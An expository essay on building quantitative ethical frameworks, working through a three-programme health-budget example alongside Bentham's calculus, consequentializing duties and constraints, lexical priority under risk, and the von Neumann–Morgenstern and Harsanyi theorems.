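# Building a quantitative ethical framework and testing whether it is complete

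## What a quantitative ethical framework is

A quantitative ethical framework is a set of moral principles precise enough to yield rankings or verdicts by calculation or proof. A health ministry that scores each treatment by the healthy years it adds, and pays for treatments in that order, has at least the beginnings of one, while a hospital committee that discusses a hard case and then votes is not using one. Philosophers and economists have tried to build them since the eighteenth century, most often as part of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the greatest total of good minus bad for everyone. But a framework need not be utilitarian, and can also contain duties, rights or bare rules of consistency.

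One reason for wanting a framework is that unaided moral judgement is not very coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) describes common-sense morality as "a bit of a mess" and gives two cases from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the first, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy man for his organs, which most people think is wrong. In the second, the driver of a runaway trolley can save five people by steering onto a side track where the trolley will kill one, which most people think is permissible or even obligatory. Both cases trade one life for five, so anyone who holds both judgements needs to explain the difference. Formalising ethics means writing that explanation precisely enough for a second person to apply it and reach the same answer.

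### Three health programmes

Suppose a health budget can pay for only one of three programmes. Programme C helps by far the most people, but each gains only about five weeks of health.

| Programme | People helped | Healthy years in each life without it | Healthy years with it | Gain per person | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 600 | 80 | 80.1 | 0.1 | 60 |

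Each programme is an option, something the decision-maker can do. An option's outcome is everything that would be true if the decision-maker chose it, so the outcome of A includes the two people who go without B and the 600 who go without C. A ranking is the relation "at least as good as" between options or outcomes. Someone who only adds up the gains ranks C first, then A, then B.

A verdict marks an option as required, permitted or forbidden. Getting a verdict from the ranking takes a rule as well. The rule "always take the best option" makes C required and the other two forbidden. The rule "any option that gains at least 45 years will do" permits both C and A.

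Adding up healthy years assumes several moral claims: that only consequences matter, that the total is what counts, and that a year is worth the same to someone who would have 20 as to someone who would have 80. It also replaces the utilitarians' pleasure with health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven such claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so a theorist can keep some and drop others. A framework need not add anything up. Some consequentialists, following G. E. Moore, hold that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of its parts. On that view, a world with a crime and its punishment may be better than a world with the crime alone, even though the punishment adds pain, and the only way to rank outcomes is to compare them as wholes.

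### Ordinal and cardinal numbers

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent a ranking. For example, the ranking C, A, B can be represented by scores of 60, 50 and 40, by 3, 2 and 1, or by 1,000, 2 and 1. These sets are interchangeable if the utility function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too.

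Suppose the ministry can either fund A for certain or toss a fair coin to choose between B and C. If the programmes score 60, 50 and 40, with A in the middle, the gamble averages 50, the same as A. If they keep the same order but score 1,000, 2 and 1, the gamble averages about 500, far more than A's 2. The order alone therefore cannot determine whether the gamble is better than A. Choices under risk need cardinal numbers, as does any method that weighs one person's gain against another's loss by adding them.

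In *Jeremy Bentham*, the economist Ken Binmore (2011) explains how such numbers can be constructed. By his account, the mathematician John von Neumann invented the standard method on the spot in the early 1940s, when his co-author Oskar Morgenstern complained that their book on game theory lacked a proper basis for its payoffs. A very good outcome is scored 100 and a very bad one 0. To score a third outcome, a person is offered lottery tickets that yield either the good outcome or the bad one, with the chance of the good one rising until the person would give up the third outcome for a ticket. If that happens at 75 per cent, the third outcome scores 75. The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, and if they were 32 and 212 the same outcome would score 167.

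That freedom limits which comparisons on a cardinal scale are meaningful. Counting every healthy year of all 612 people, instead of only the gains, gives C a score of 48,600, A 48,590 and B 48,580. The gaps are still ten years each, so C still beats A by as much as A beats B. But C's score is now only 0.04% larger than B's, down from 50%, because the ratio between scores depends on where the counting starts.

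The lottery method also measures one person at a time. Binmore likens comparing two people's raw scores to judging which of two rooms is warmer from thermometers that may use different scales. Measuring in healthy years only appears to avoid this problem, because a healthy year may not represent the same amount of wellbeing for each person.

### Bentham's calculus

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, wanted cardinal numbers long before anyone had a theory of them. Francis Hutcheson had already applied mathematics to morals, publishing formulas in 1725, but Bentham's attempt is the one people remember. It takes up the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he printed in 1780 and published in 1789.

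In Bentham's calculus, pleasure is the only good and pain the only bad. The value of a pleasure or pain to a person, taken by itself, depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon it comes). To judge the act that produces it, Bentham adds fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. The last factor is extent, the number of people the pleasure or pain reaches.

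The evaluator then works person by person, starting with one of the people the act affects most directly. They write down the value of each pleasure and pain the act produces at first, then of each one that comes later, and take the balance between total pleasure and total pain. They do the same for everyone else concerned, add up the balances on the side of pleasure and those on the side of pain, and compare the two sums. With healthy years standing in for pleasure, this procedure ranks C first.

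The chapter gives no unit of intensity and no rate for trading intensity against duration. Bentham defends the calculus by arguing that people already value property this way. An estate in land is worth more the longer a man will hold it, the more certain he is to get it and the sooner he will possess it. Yet Bentham concedes that nobody pricing an estate considers the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, since that depends on how each owner uses it. The comparison therefore supports the easier parts of the calculus, which are duration, certainty and nearness, but does not help with the hard part of measuring intensity.

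Bentham seems to have known this. Michael Quinn argues in *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) that Bentham regarded a refusal to calculate as a refusal to be rational, while recognising that a legislator has only indirect access to anyone's pleasure. Quinn cites a manuscript in which Bentham says that pleasure, unlike money, does not come in parts that one can count. Binmore reports that Bentham compared adding different people's happiness to adding apples to pears, and called the additivity of happiness a "fictitious postulatum". Bentham kept adding anyway, and his successors grew bolder. In 1879 the economist Francis Edgeworth opened *The Hedonical Calculus* by posing, in the style of a mathematics paper, the problem of finding the distribution of means and of labour, and the quality and number of the population, that give the greatest possible happiness.

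### Gensler's formal ethics

The American philosopher Harry Gensler, by contrast, formalised ethics without measuring anything. In *Formal Ethics* (2002, first published in 1996), he studies principles that can be written using only variables and a few abstract terms such as "ought", "believe", "desire" and "act". "Treat others as you want to be treated" is such a principle, but "Don't steal" is what Gensler calls a material principle, because "steal" is a concrete term.

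His model is formal logic. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends on the form of the argument, and anyone in doubt can work it out, as with multiplication. Logicians reject a form by finding an instance of it with true premises and a false conclusion. For example, someone in Chicago might reason, "If I'm in Texas, I'm in the US; I'm in the US; so I'm in Texas." Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so every argument that relies on this form is invalid.

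Gensler tests ethical principles in the same way. Taken literally, "Follow your conscience" implies that a man whose conscience approves of murder ought to commit it. Gensler's revised principle forbids believing that you ought to do something while failing to do it, so the would-be murderer can comply by giving up the belief. The full system adds four axioms to ordinary logic. In plain words, they require people to be consistent, take the necessary means to their ends, practise what they preach and judge similar cases similarly.

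Gensler deliberately kept his axioms far short of a complete moral theory. He wanted principles that people with very different moralities could share, as they share logic. Of the 178 philosophical arguments he counted in his own logic textbook, only five depended for their validity on a disputed principle. Axioms chosen for such wide agreement give little guidance on the health budget. An official who approves of funding A in one town cannot consistently condemn the same choice in another town exactly like it, but the axioms can never show that A, B or C is the wrong programme to fund.

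A quantitative framework can fall between Bentham's calculus, which would rank any set of options if someone could supply the numbers, and Gensler's axioms, which need no numbers and leave the three programmes unranked. One example is the "geometric method" that the philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed for the ethics of technology, described in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Its users judge how similar an uncertain case is to one they already know how to resolve, then apply the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The numbers measure similarity between cases and come from intuition.

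### The standard and the method of deciding

Amanda Askell's post *Act utilitarianism* distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is what it takes for an act to be right, from a decision procedure, which is something people use when thinking about what to do. This distinction is the usual reply to the common complaint that utilitarianism would have people work out every consequence of every act for all time, which is impossible. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that objections based on the difficulty of applying the theory fail because they confuse the two. Bentham had already written that nobody should expect his process to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment".

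A utilitarian can hold that most people should not try to calculate utilities, because they would miscalculate and do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two analogies. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers don't need to calculate forces before they swing. Total return is the criterion of a good investment, but the best way to get a good return may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it.

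Critics answer that this deprives the theory of its force, since agents end up ignoring it when they make real decisions. Defenders reply that people can still use the criterion to choose among procedures. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker sees a further tension in telling people to decide mostly by rules while denying that rules play any part in making acts right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Holly Smith has set out a "Useability Demand", under which a moral principle is acceptable only if people can use it to guide decisions.

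This reply works in fewer cases for a quantitative framework than for utilitarianism in general. Someone who offers a framework purely as a criterion only has to show that its verdicts are right given all the facts. But a framework offered to a health ministry is a procedure, so its proponent has to answer for the results when tired officials use poor estimates. The criterion and the procedure can also disagree within a single framework. If a ministry's estimates of very small benefits are unreliable, it may gain more healthy years in the long run by ignoring any benefit under two months per person. The criterion that ranks C first would then justify a rule that excludes C.

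### What calculation offers, and a first doubt

Many people will find it absurd to spend the whole budget on five extra weeks for those who already have 80 good years. Because the calculation makes its premises explicit, they have to say which step they reject: the estimates, the choice to count only healthy years, the equal value of each year, or the adding. The results are also repeatable. Two analysts who apply the same rule to the same table must reach the same ranking, and if they do not, one of them has made a mistake that the other can find.

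A sum looks just as precise when its inputs are guesses. C leads because each of its 600 people gains a tenth of a year, or about 36 days. If the true figure is 30 days, C's total drops to roughly 49 years and A moves into first place. An error of one week per person in a forecast about whole lifetimes is enough to reverse the result, and the total of 60 doesn't show this.

Better data might fix that, but other inputs can't yet be measured. Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* traces how Bentham handled the possibility that some people have a greater capacity for happiness than others. Bentham had no way to measure the differences, so he proposed assuming that everyone's capacity is equal, arguing that this was at least as close to the truth as any other general assumption. This is a sensible default, but Bentham's argument that an equal distribution of wealth produces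 the most happiness depends entirely on it. Edgeworth, working in the same hedonistic tradition, found a strong argument for inequality in differences in people's capacity for happiness.

People who rely on their own judgement also make assumptions about capacity, and seldom notice them, so unaided opinion has no advantage here. But the calculation adds a risk of false authority, because a reader who sees 60 against 50 may think the question is settled. The sensible precaution is to publish any ranking with the changes in the inputs that would reverse it.

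Even with honest inputs a framework can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expects a moral theory to be consistent, to cover the phenomena, to cohere with considered judgements and to be applicable. For a quantitative framework, the tests are these:

- Consistency: the principles never yield contradictory verdicts or rankings.
- Completeness: the framework has no gaps of the kind that matter for its purpose, whether in its rankings, its verdicts, the considerations it includes or the sentences it can prove.
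- Fit with intuitions, the moral judgements that people make without inferring them from a theory.
- Comparison with unaided opinion: people decide better with the framework than without it.
- Performance on real decisions, with the information and time that decision-makers actually have.

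## Writing duties and rights into a ranking

Suppose the ministry once promised a patients' group that it would not pay for programmes like C. Only funding C would break that promise. A sum of healthy years doesn't include the broken promise, so C still comes first with 60. The simplest repair is to subtract a penalty, k, measured in healthy years, so that C scores 60 − k. C falls behind A when k exceeds 10 and behind B when k exceeds 20. If k is 15, the order is A, C, B.

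Many moral theories give promises a different role. Non-consequentialist theories hold that something besides results can make an act right or wrong. The deontological ones consist largely of duties and rights. Some of these duties are constraints, which limit what people may do even for a better total result. Anyone who wants to include these theories in a framework has to find out whether a ranking can reproduce their verdicts.

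### The recipe for consequentialising

Consequentialising a theory means finding a ranking of outcomes under which choosing the top-ranked option always gives the theory's own verdicts. James Dreier published the basic method in 1993. It counts whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. *Going Algorithmic* (Baumann 2025) divides the full procedure into two steps, and Dreier's method is the first.

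Counting a broken promise as part of an outcome can look like a cheat, because the breach is not an effect of breaking the promise in the way that a patient's disappointment is. In the 1960s the philosopher Oldenquist tried to treat such things as effects, arguing that a lie is a causal consequence of speaking in a certain way. Baumann thinks this comes close to redefining the word "consequence". Later writers instead use "outcome" in a broad sense that covers what would be true if the ministry funded C, including that it had broken its promise.

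The second move is to let the ranking vary with the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains why with the case of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise only by breaking one of his own. By common sense, Abe should keep his promise. A neutral ranking, which is the same for everybody, can't produce that result. If each broken promise lowers an outcome's value by k, then breaking his promise lowers it by k and keeping it lowers it by 2k, and raising k widens the gap.

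Giving Abe's promises extra weight doesn't help either. Let a be the weight of a breach by Abe, and b the weight of a breach by Bert or Carl. The ranking favours Abe keeping his promise only if a is more than 2b. But suppose Bert could break one promise to let Abe keep two. By common sense, Bert should keep his own promise too, so b must be more than 2a. Together, the two conditions imply that a is more than 4a, which is impossible if a is positive.

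The solution is to give each agent a separate ranking. Abe's ranking places the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which the other two keep theirs, and Bert's does the same for Bert. The outcome in which Abe keeps his promise is then "better relative to Abe", which does not mean better for Abe, since he may lose money by keeping it. The ranking may also have to vary with time, because most deontologists would forbid Abe to break one promise today to stop himself breaking two next year.

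Critics such as Mark Schroeder object that theorists invented the notion of "better relative to", so nobody can find it intuitively compelling that people should do what is best relative to them. One reply is to rank outcomes by what each person ought to prefer. Most people would accept that a parent may prefer their own child's safety to that of a stranger's child, and that the stranger may prefer the reverse.

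Permissions need another device. If you have a severe headache and only one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache, taking the aspirin yourself relieves more pain, but giving it away also seems permissible. Ted Sider's self-other utilitarianism uses two rankings, one by everyone's wellbeing and one by the wellbeing of everyone except the agent. An option is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. This allows you to sacrifice yourself but not to favour yourself, so a variant multiplies the agent's own wellbeing by ten in the first ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the figure of ten seems arbitrary.

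People consequentialise moral theories for different reasons. Some find it compelling that an act is right when no available alternative has a better outcome, and want to keep that idea without the verdicts that make utilitarianism hard to accept. Others, including Dreier, want to show that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant. Seth Lazar's reason is closest to the purposes of a quantitative framework. He consequentialises his own deontological theory so that he can use decision theory to work out its verdicts when the facts are uncertain.

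### Brown's proof that some theories do not fit

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) proves that the recipe does not work on every theory. If it did, we would learn nothing about a theory's verdicts from calling it consequentialist. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are those whose outcomes rank at least as high as every alternative's. Complete means that for any two worlds, at least one is ranked at least as good as the other. Transitive means that whenever x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, x also ranks at least as high as z. Brown leaves out any claim about why acts are right, so that theories are as easy as possible to consequentialise.

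He then shows that a theory meets the definition if and only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same ones are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice where x is available.

The proof builds the ranking from choices between two options. An option y counts as at least as good as x if y is right when x is the only alternative. The ban on dilemmas makes this ranking complete. The ban and dominance together make it transitive and extend it to choices among more than two options. Under agent neutrality, the same ranking applies to everyone.

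A theory that violates any of the conditions therefore cannot be consequentialised in Brown's sense. Abe's duty violates agent neutrality. Absolute prohibitions can violate the ban on dilemmas. Suppose the ministry has also promised A to one town and B to another, and can still afford only one programme. If breaking a promise is always wrong, all three programmes are wrong, because each breaks at least one promise. But a complete ranking of the three always has at least one at the top, so at least one must be permitted.

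Dominance is less intuitive, but the ministry can violate it with a reasonable-looking rule. Suppose it permits any programme that gains at least 80% as many healthy years as the best one available. When all three are available, C is the best at 60, so the threshold is 48, and A is permitted but B is forbidden. If C drops out, A is the best at 50, so the threshold falls to 40 and B is permitted alongside A. No fixed ranking of A and B fits both verdicts. Brown uses the same 80% rule in his example of such a "satisficing" theory, and he shows that self-other utilitarianism violates dominance too.

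Among consequentialisers, Dreier dismisses theories with dilemmas as implausible, while Martin Peterson would represent a dilemma with a circular ranking. A is above B, B above C and C above A, so every option is worse than some other option. This gives up transitivity. Brown also considers an incomplete ranking, in which no option is at least as good as all the others. But he argues that an option still counts as one of the best if nothing is better than it, and any choice between finitely many options includes at least one such option.

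Brown objects that giving each agent their own ranking abandons the idea of a single good. He tries combining the separate rankings into one ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and a person. But nobody has to choose between being Abe in one world and being Bert in another, so the verdicts don't determine how those pairs compare. Many different combined rankings fit the verdicts equally well, but the definition requires exactly one.

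That objection matters for what deserves to be called consequentialism, but much less to a ministry, which can keep a separate ranking for every agent in a spreadsheet. The practical lesson of the proof is that a score based only on the outcome cannot reproduce Abe's duty or the 80% rule. The score would also need to account for who is choosing and what other options are available.

### Which properties matter, and how they matter

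Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, build those inputs in from the start. They begin with the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who doesn't take the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the guest may take only the small one. No ranking of the three pieces gives both results, because the medium piece would have to tie with the small one and also rank below it.

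One could describe the options in more detail, treating "the medium piece when there is a big one" and "the medium piece when there isn't" as different options. Dietrich and List show that a ranking can then reproduce any verdicts, provided each option appears in only one situation. But such a ranking only restates the verdicts in another form.

Their alternative represents a theory by specifying which properties of the options are relevant in each context, together with a weighing relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which others. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, then x is permissible in K exactly when N(x, K) weakly outweighs N(y, K) for every available option y. In the cake example, the relevant property is being polite, and whether a piece has it depends on what else is on the plate.

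The same method handles constraints. In a case by Bernard Williams, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine if a passer-by, Jim, kills the tenth. A theory that counts only the number of deaths requires Jim to accept. Dietrich and List represent the opposing theory by adding a second relevant property, that the person choosing the option would kill someone. Any set of properties that includes this one ranks below any set without it, so Jim must refuse. They also stipulate that a set with this property does not outweigh anything, even itself. If all Jim's options were killings, none would therefore be permissible. Brown's definition excludes dilemmas of this kind.

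For the ministry, the relevant properties are the number of healthy years gained and whether the choice breaks a promise. If each healthy year has a weight of 1 and a broken promise has a weight of −k, a choice that gains 60 healthy years and breaks a promise scores 60 − k. Dietrich and List call a theory atomistic if adding the same further property to two sets of properties never changes which set ranks higher. A sum of fixed weights is a special case. Some theories are not atomistic. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, for example, argues that a feature that counts against an act in one case can count for it in another. Illegality is usually a reason not to do something, but it can be a reason to do it if the point is to protest against a law that should not exist. If promises work the same way, for example because a promise obtained by fraud counts for nothing, no single k is right for all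 of them.

Properties that depend on the alternatives can also reconcile verdicts that seem to contradict each other. Take three options: curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. Dietrich and List suppose that these produce 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of wellbeing. Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. Dietrich and List remove this apparent circle by adding the property of being disrespectful, which an option has if it leaves somebody with a very much greater loss than anyone would suffer under an alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when the dying person could be saved instead, and the weighing relation stays transitive. An official who objects to spending the whole budget on five extra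 weeks each for 600 people could state the objection this way.

If any logically possible property may count as relevant, Dietrich and List's method can represent every conceivable set of verdicts, including absurd ones. For example, someone could use it to "explain" that C is permissible because C has the property of being C in this year's budget. Dietrich and List therefore suggest restricting the properties, perhaps to those that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. Much of the moral argument is then about which properties to allow, and their formalism does not settle that.

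### The same verdicts for different reasons

Two theories can give the same verdict in every case and still differ on what makes acts right. Suppose two officials both reject C. The first subtracts 15 healthy years for a broken promise, which leaves C with 45 against A's 50. The second thinks C has the better outcome, but that the ministry owes it to the patients' group to keep its word unless breaking it would gain at least 15 more healthy years than the best alternative. C gains only ten more than A. The two rules give the same verdict on any set of programmes, but only the first official thinks C is wrong because its outcome is worse.

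Dietrich and List compare this with science, where two theories can make the same observable predictions but explain them differently. They call it the underdetermination of moral theory by its verdicts. Baumann argues that it may be very widespread, because one can also "deontologise" a consequentialist theory, or restate it in terms of duties. The first step is to list an instruction for every verdict, such as "don't kill Jones". Shelly Kagan dismissed this kind of list as a shopping list. Baumann suggests making it more general by using W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which are real duties that others can outweigh in a particular case. The last step is to add a new explanation. Douglas Portmore's example is a Kantian who agrees with utilitarians about every act, and holds that we treat humanity as an end in itself exactly when we give equal consideration to everyone's interest in the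 greatest total utility.

The result may not deserve to be called a theory, and Baumann admits that it may be much less systematic than the traditional ones. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann likens both recipes to an algorithm that generates an empirically equivalent rival for any scientific theory. Such algorithms are powerful, but critics may call them gimmicks. A more natural example may be Derek Parfit's claim that the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism converge. Baumann thinks this claim becomes more valuable once one asks how complete each theory is.

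Dreier would say that the two officials don't really disagree. On his view, our idea of a good outcome depends on what we ought to choose, so calling C's outcome "worse" adds nothing to the verdict. The two rules are equivalent, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Baumann tentatively replies that the explanations still differ. Even if an act respects persons exactly when its outcome ranks highest, being right because it respects persons is different from being right because its outcome ranks highest. Frances Kamm, for example, bases constraints on people's inviolability, their status as beings whom others may not violate. A ranking can count violations as bad, but choosing one outcome over another cannot make anyone more or less inviolable.

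I find Baumann's reply more convincing for moral philosophy, but a ministry can use either official's rule without deciding the matter.

The choice of explanation matters once the rule has to be extended. If the patients' group releases the ministry from its promise, the official who thinks in terms of what is owed has an obvious reason to drop the 15-year margin, while the other has to decide whether breaking a waived promise still makes an outcome worse. The two officials agree on the cases tested so far, so those cases cannot show which explanation is right.

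### Constraints under risk

So far the ministry has known that funding C would break its promise. Suppose instead that its lawyers estimate the probability of a breach at p. The standard method is to multiply the penalty k by p, so C scores 60 − pk. With k at 100, C ranks first when p is below 10% and last when p is above 20%.

An absolute ban is harder to represent in a ranking. The usual method is an infinite penalty, which puts C last when the breach is certain. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of a breach puts C last. Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that almost any act has some chance of breaking a promise the agent has forgotten. With an infinite penalty, an absolute duty to keep promises would therefore make almost every act wrong.

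With infinite disvalues, the scores also no longer distinguish large risks from small ones. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three drugs. Each will cure a fatal disease, but their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. If a death has infinite disvalue, all three drugs score minus infinity, so a rule of choosing the highest score permits the doctor to give any of them.

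Smith, building on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, fixes this by scoring each option with a pair of numbers instead of one. The second number matters only if the first is tied, which is a form of lexical priority. For the ministry, the first number would be minus the expected number of broken promises, and the second would be the healthy years gained. The doctor must now give the safest drug. But if A carries a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a promise and B carries none, the ministry must fund B and give up ten healthy years. Since estimated risks will rarely tie exactly, healthy years would hardly ever affect the decision.

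If the ban applied only when a breach was certain, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a threshold. In Smith's version, we ignore any outcome whose probability is below some small figure, recalculate the probabilities of the rest, and then compare the pairs. With the threshold at 1%, the ministry can ignore A's one-in-a-million risk and fund A, while a 5% chance of a breach would still put C last. This matches how people behave. Most of us would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, even though any drive could kill someone, and even if we think no number of headaches is as bad as a death.

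The threshold causes trouble when risks accumulate. Suppose the ministry is considering two separate actions, each with large benefits and an independent 0.9% chance of breaking a promise. Each risk is below the threshold, so each action is permissible whether or not the ministry takes the other. But taking both carries about a 1.8% chance of breaking at least one promise, so taking both is forbidden. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of two actions is permissible whether or not you take the other, then taking both is permissible.

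A defender could apply the threshold to the whole series of acts. Huemer objects with the example of criminal trials. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to punish the innocent, with a threshold of 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. Over a million convictions, they should expect to punish about ten innocent people, and the chance of punishing at least one is over 99.9%. The ban would then rule out a justice system far more careful than any real one. If the defender instead counts only the risks each person has imposed, a juror who had already helped to convict someone whose guilt was in doubt would, oddly, need stronger evidence in the next trial than a juror who had not.

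Another reply is to require that no particular person face more than, say, a 10% chance of having their rights violated. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%, so the rule forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of the city.

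Whether a risk exceeds a threshold also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. A 2% chance that the ministry will break its promise this year is above a 1% threshold. But it can be divided into a 0.5% chance for each quarter, all of which are below the threshold. Smith accepts that ignoring small risks could destabilise the whole method, and proposes identifying negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

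Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If a breach that is certain to happen has weight W, then a probability p of that breach has weight p × W, which is the ministry's formula with W in place of k. The weight can be very large, but a big enough benefit will always outweigh it, which an absolutist denies. Huemer doubts that any evidence favours the absolute version over a heavy finite one. The three programmes provide no such evidence when the breach is certain, because every k above 20 puts C last, just as an absolute ban does. The two versions differ when the risk is small. With k at 1,000, C ranks first until the chance of a breach reaches 1%, and with k at 10,000, until it reaches 0.1%.

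## Measuring wellbeing and adding it up across people

Every score so far, including the penalty for a broken promise, has been in healthy years, which are only a proxy for wellbeing. Adding up wellbeing itself requires a number for how well each person's life goes, and these numbers must be comparable between people.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The lottery-ticket method that Binmore describes gives coherent scores only if a person's preferences are orderly enough. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying four axioms are orderly enough. Their theorem has since been verified with proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof. Let L, M and N be lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. L ≿ M means that L is at least as good as M, and L ~ M means that they are equally good. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives L with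 probability p and N otherwise.

- Completeness: L ≿ M or M ≿ L. The person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, there is a probability p such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. No outcome is so good or so bad that the odds cannot make up for it.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same thing into both lotteries, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order.

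If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that L ≿ M exactly when L's expected utility, the average of u weighted by probability, is at least as high as M's. Any other function that does this has the form au + b, where a > 0, so the preferences fix everything about u except its unit and its zero.

The ticket method constructs a utility function by matching each outcome with an equally good ticket, which is a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. An outcome's score is its ticket's chance of the best outcome, so the best outcome scores 1 and the worst 0. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has such a ticket, and independence lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its ticket. A fair coin toss between outcomes that score 0.4 and 0.8 therefore becomes a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Lotteries with a higher chance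 of the best outcome are better.

The absolute bans in the last section violate continuity, so no finite penalty could represent them. The theorem also doesn't show that u measures happiness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as whatever can legitimately be averaged.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi applied these axioms to a whole society. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy them and that society's ranking does too. He linked the two with a Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In its weakest form, Pareto indifference, it requires that if everyone finds two lotteries equally good, society ranks them equally. The result, in the notation of Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, is that society's utility function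 must be a weighted sum:

u₀ = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ + β

Here u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the n people, the α's are weights, and β is a constant that does not affect the ranking.

The proof describes each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives the n people. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list must get the same social score, so the score depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities for the two. Because society also uses expected utility, its score is halfway too. The same reasoning holds for every other probability, so the social score changes linearly between any two lists. The score must therefore be a weighted sum of the n people's expected utilities, plus a constant.

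Pareto indifference alone allows a person's weight to be zero or negative. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) gives conditions that rule these out. If society must rank L at least as high as M whenever everyone does, it can use weights that are never negative. If it must also rank L strictly higher whenever everyone ranks L at least as high and at least one person strictly prefers it, the weights can all be positive.

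The theorem does not make the weights equal, and "equal weights" has no definite meaning until people's utilities are measured in comparable units. Suppose the ministry can help either Ann or Bob, and that each has a utility scale from 0 to 100. Help would raise Ann's utility by 40 or Bob's by 50, so with equal weights the ministry would help Bob. But a scale from 0 to 200 fits Ann's preferences just as well. On that scale she would gain 80, so with equal weights the ministry would help her instead.

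*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) separates Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which gives a weighted sum, from his utilitarian theorem, which gives an unweighted one. The utilitarian theorem adds a common scale for everyone's utility and a condition of impartiality, under which it makes no difference if Ann and Bob swap places. The weights must then be equal, because swapping two people with different weights could change the total.

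Harsanyi had reached a similar conclusion in 1953 by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society. An observer whose preferences satisfy the four axioms ranks societies by average expected utility. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, treats both arguments as foundations for "weighted utilitarian" rules.

### Comparing one person's wellbeing with another's

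A framework that makes no comparisons between people has very little information with which to rank outcomes. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) cites the best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem covers rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking, using only each person's order of the options. Arrow proved that no such rule can respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options solely by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that more rules become possible once some comparisons between people are allowed. Harsanyi's weighted sum doesn't contradict Arrow, because it concerns one fixed set of preferences and uses information about risk that Arrow's rules leave out.

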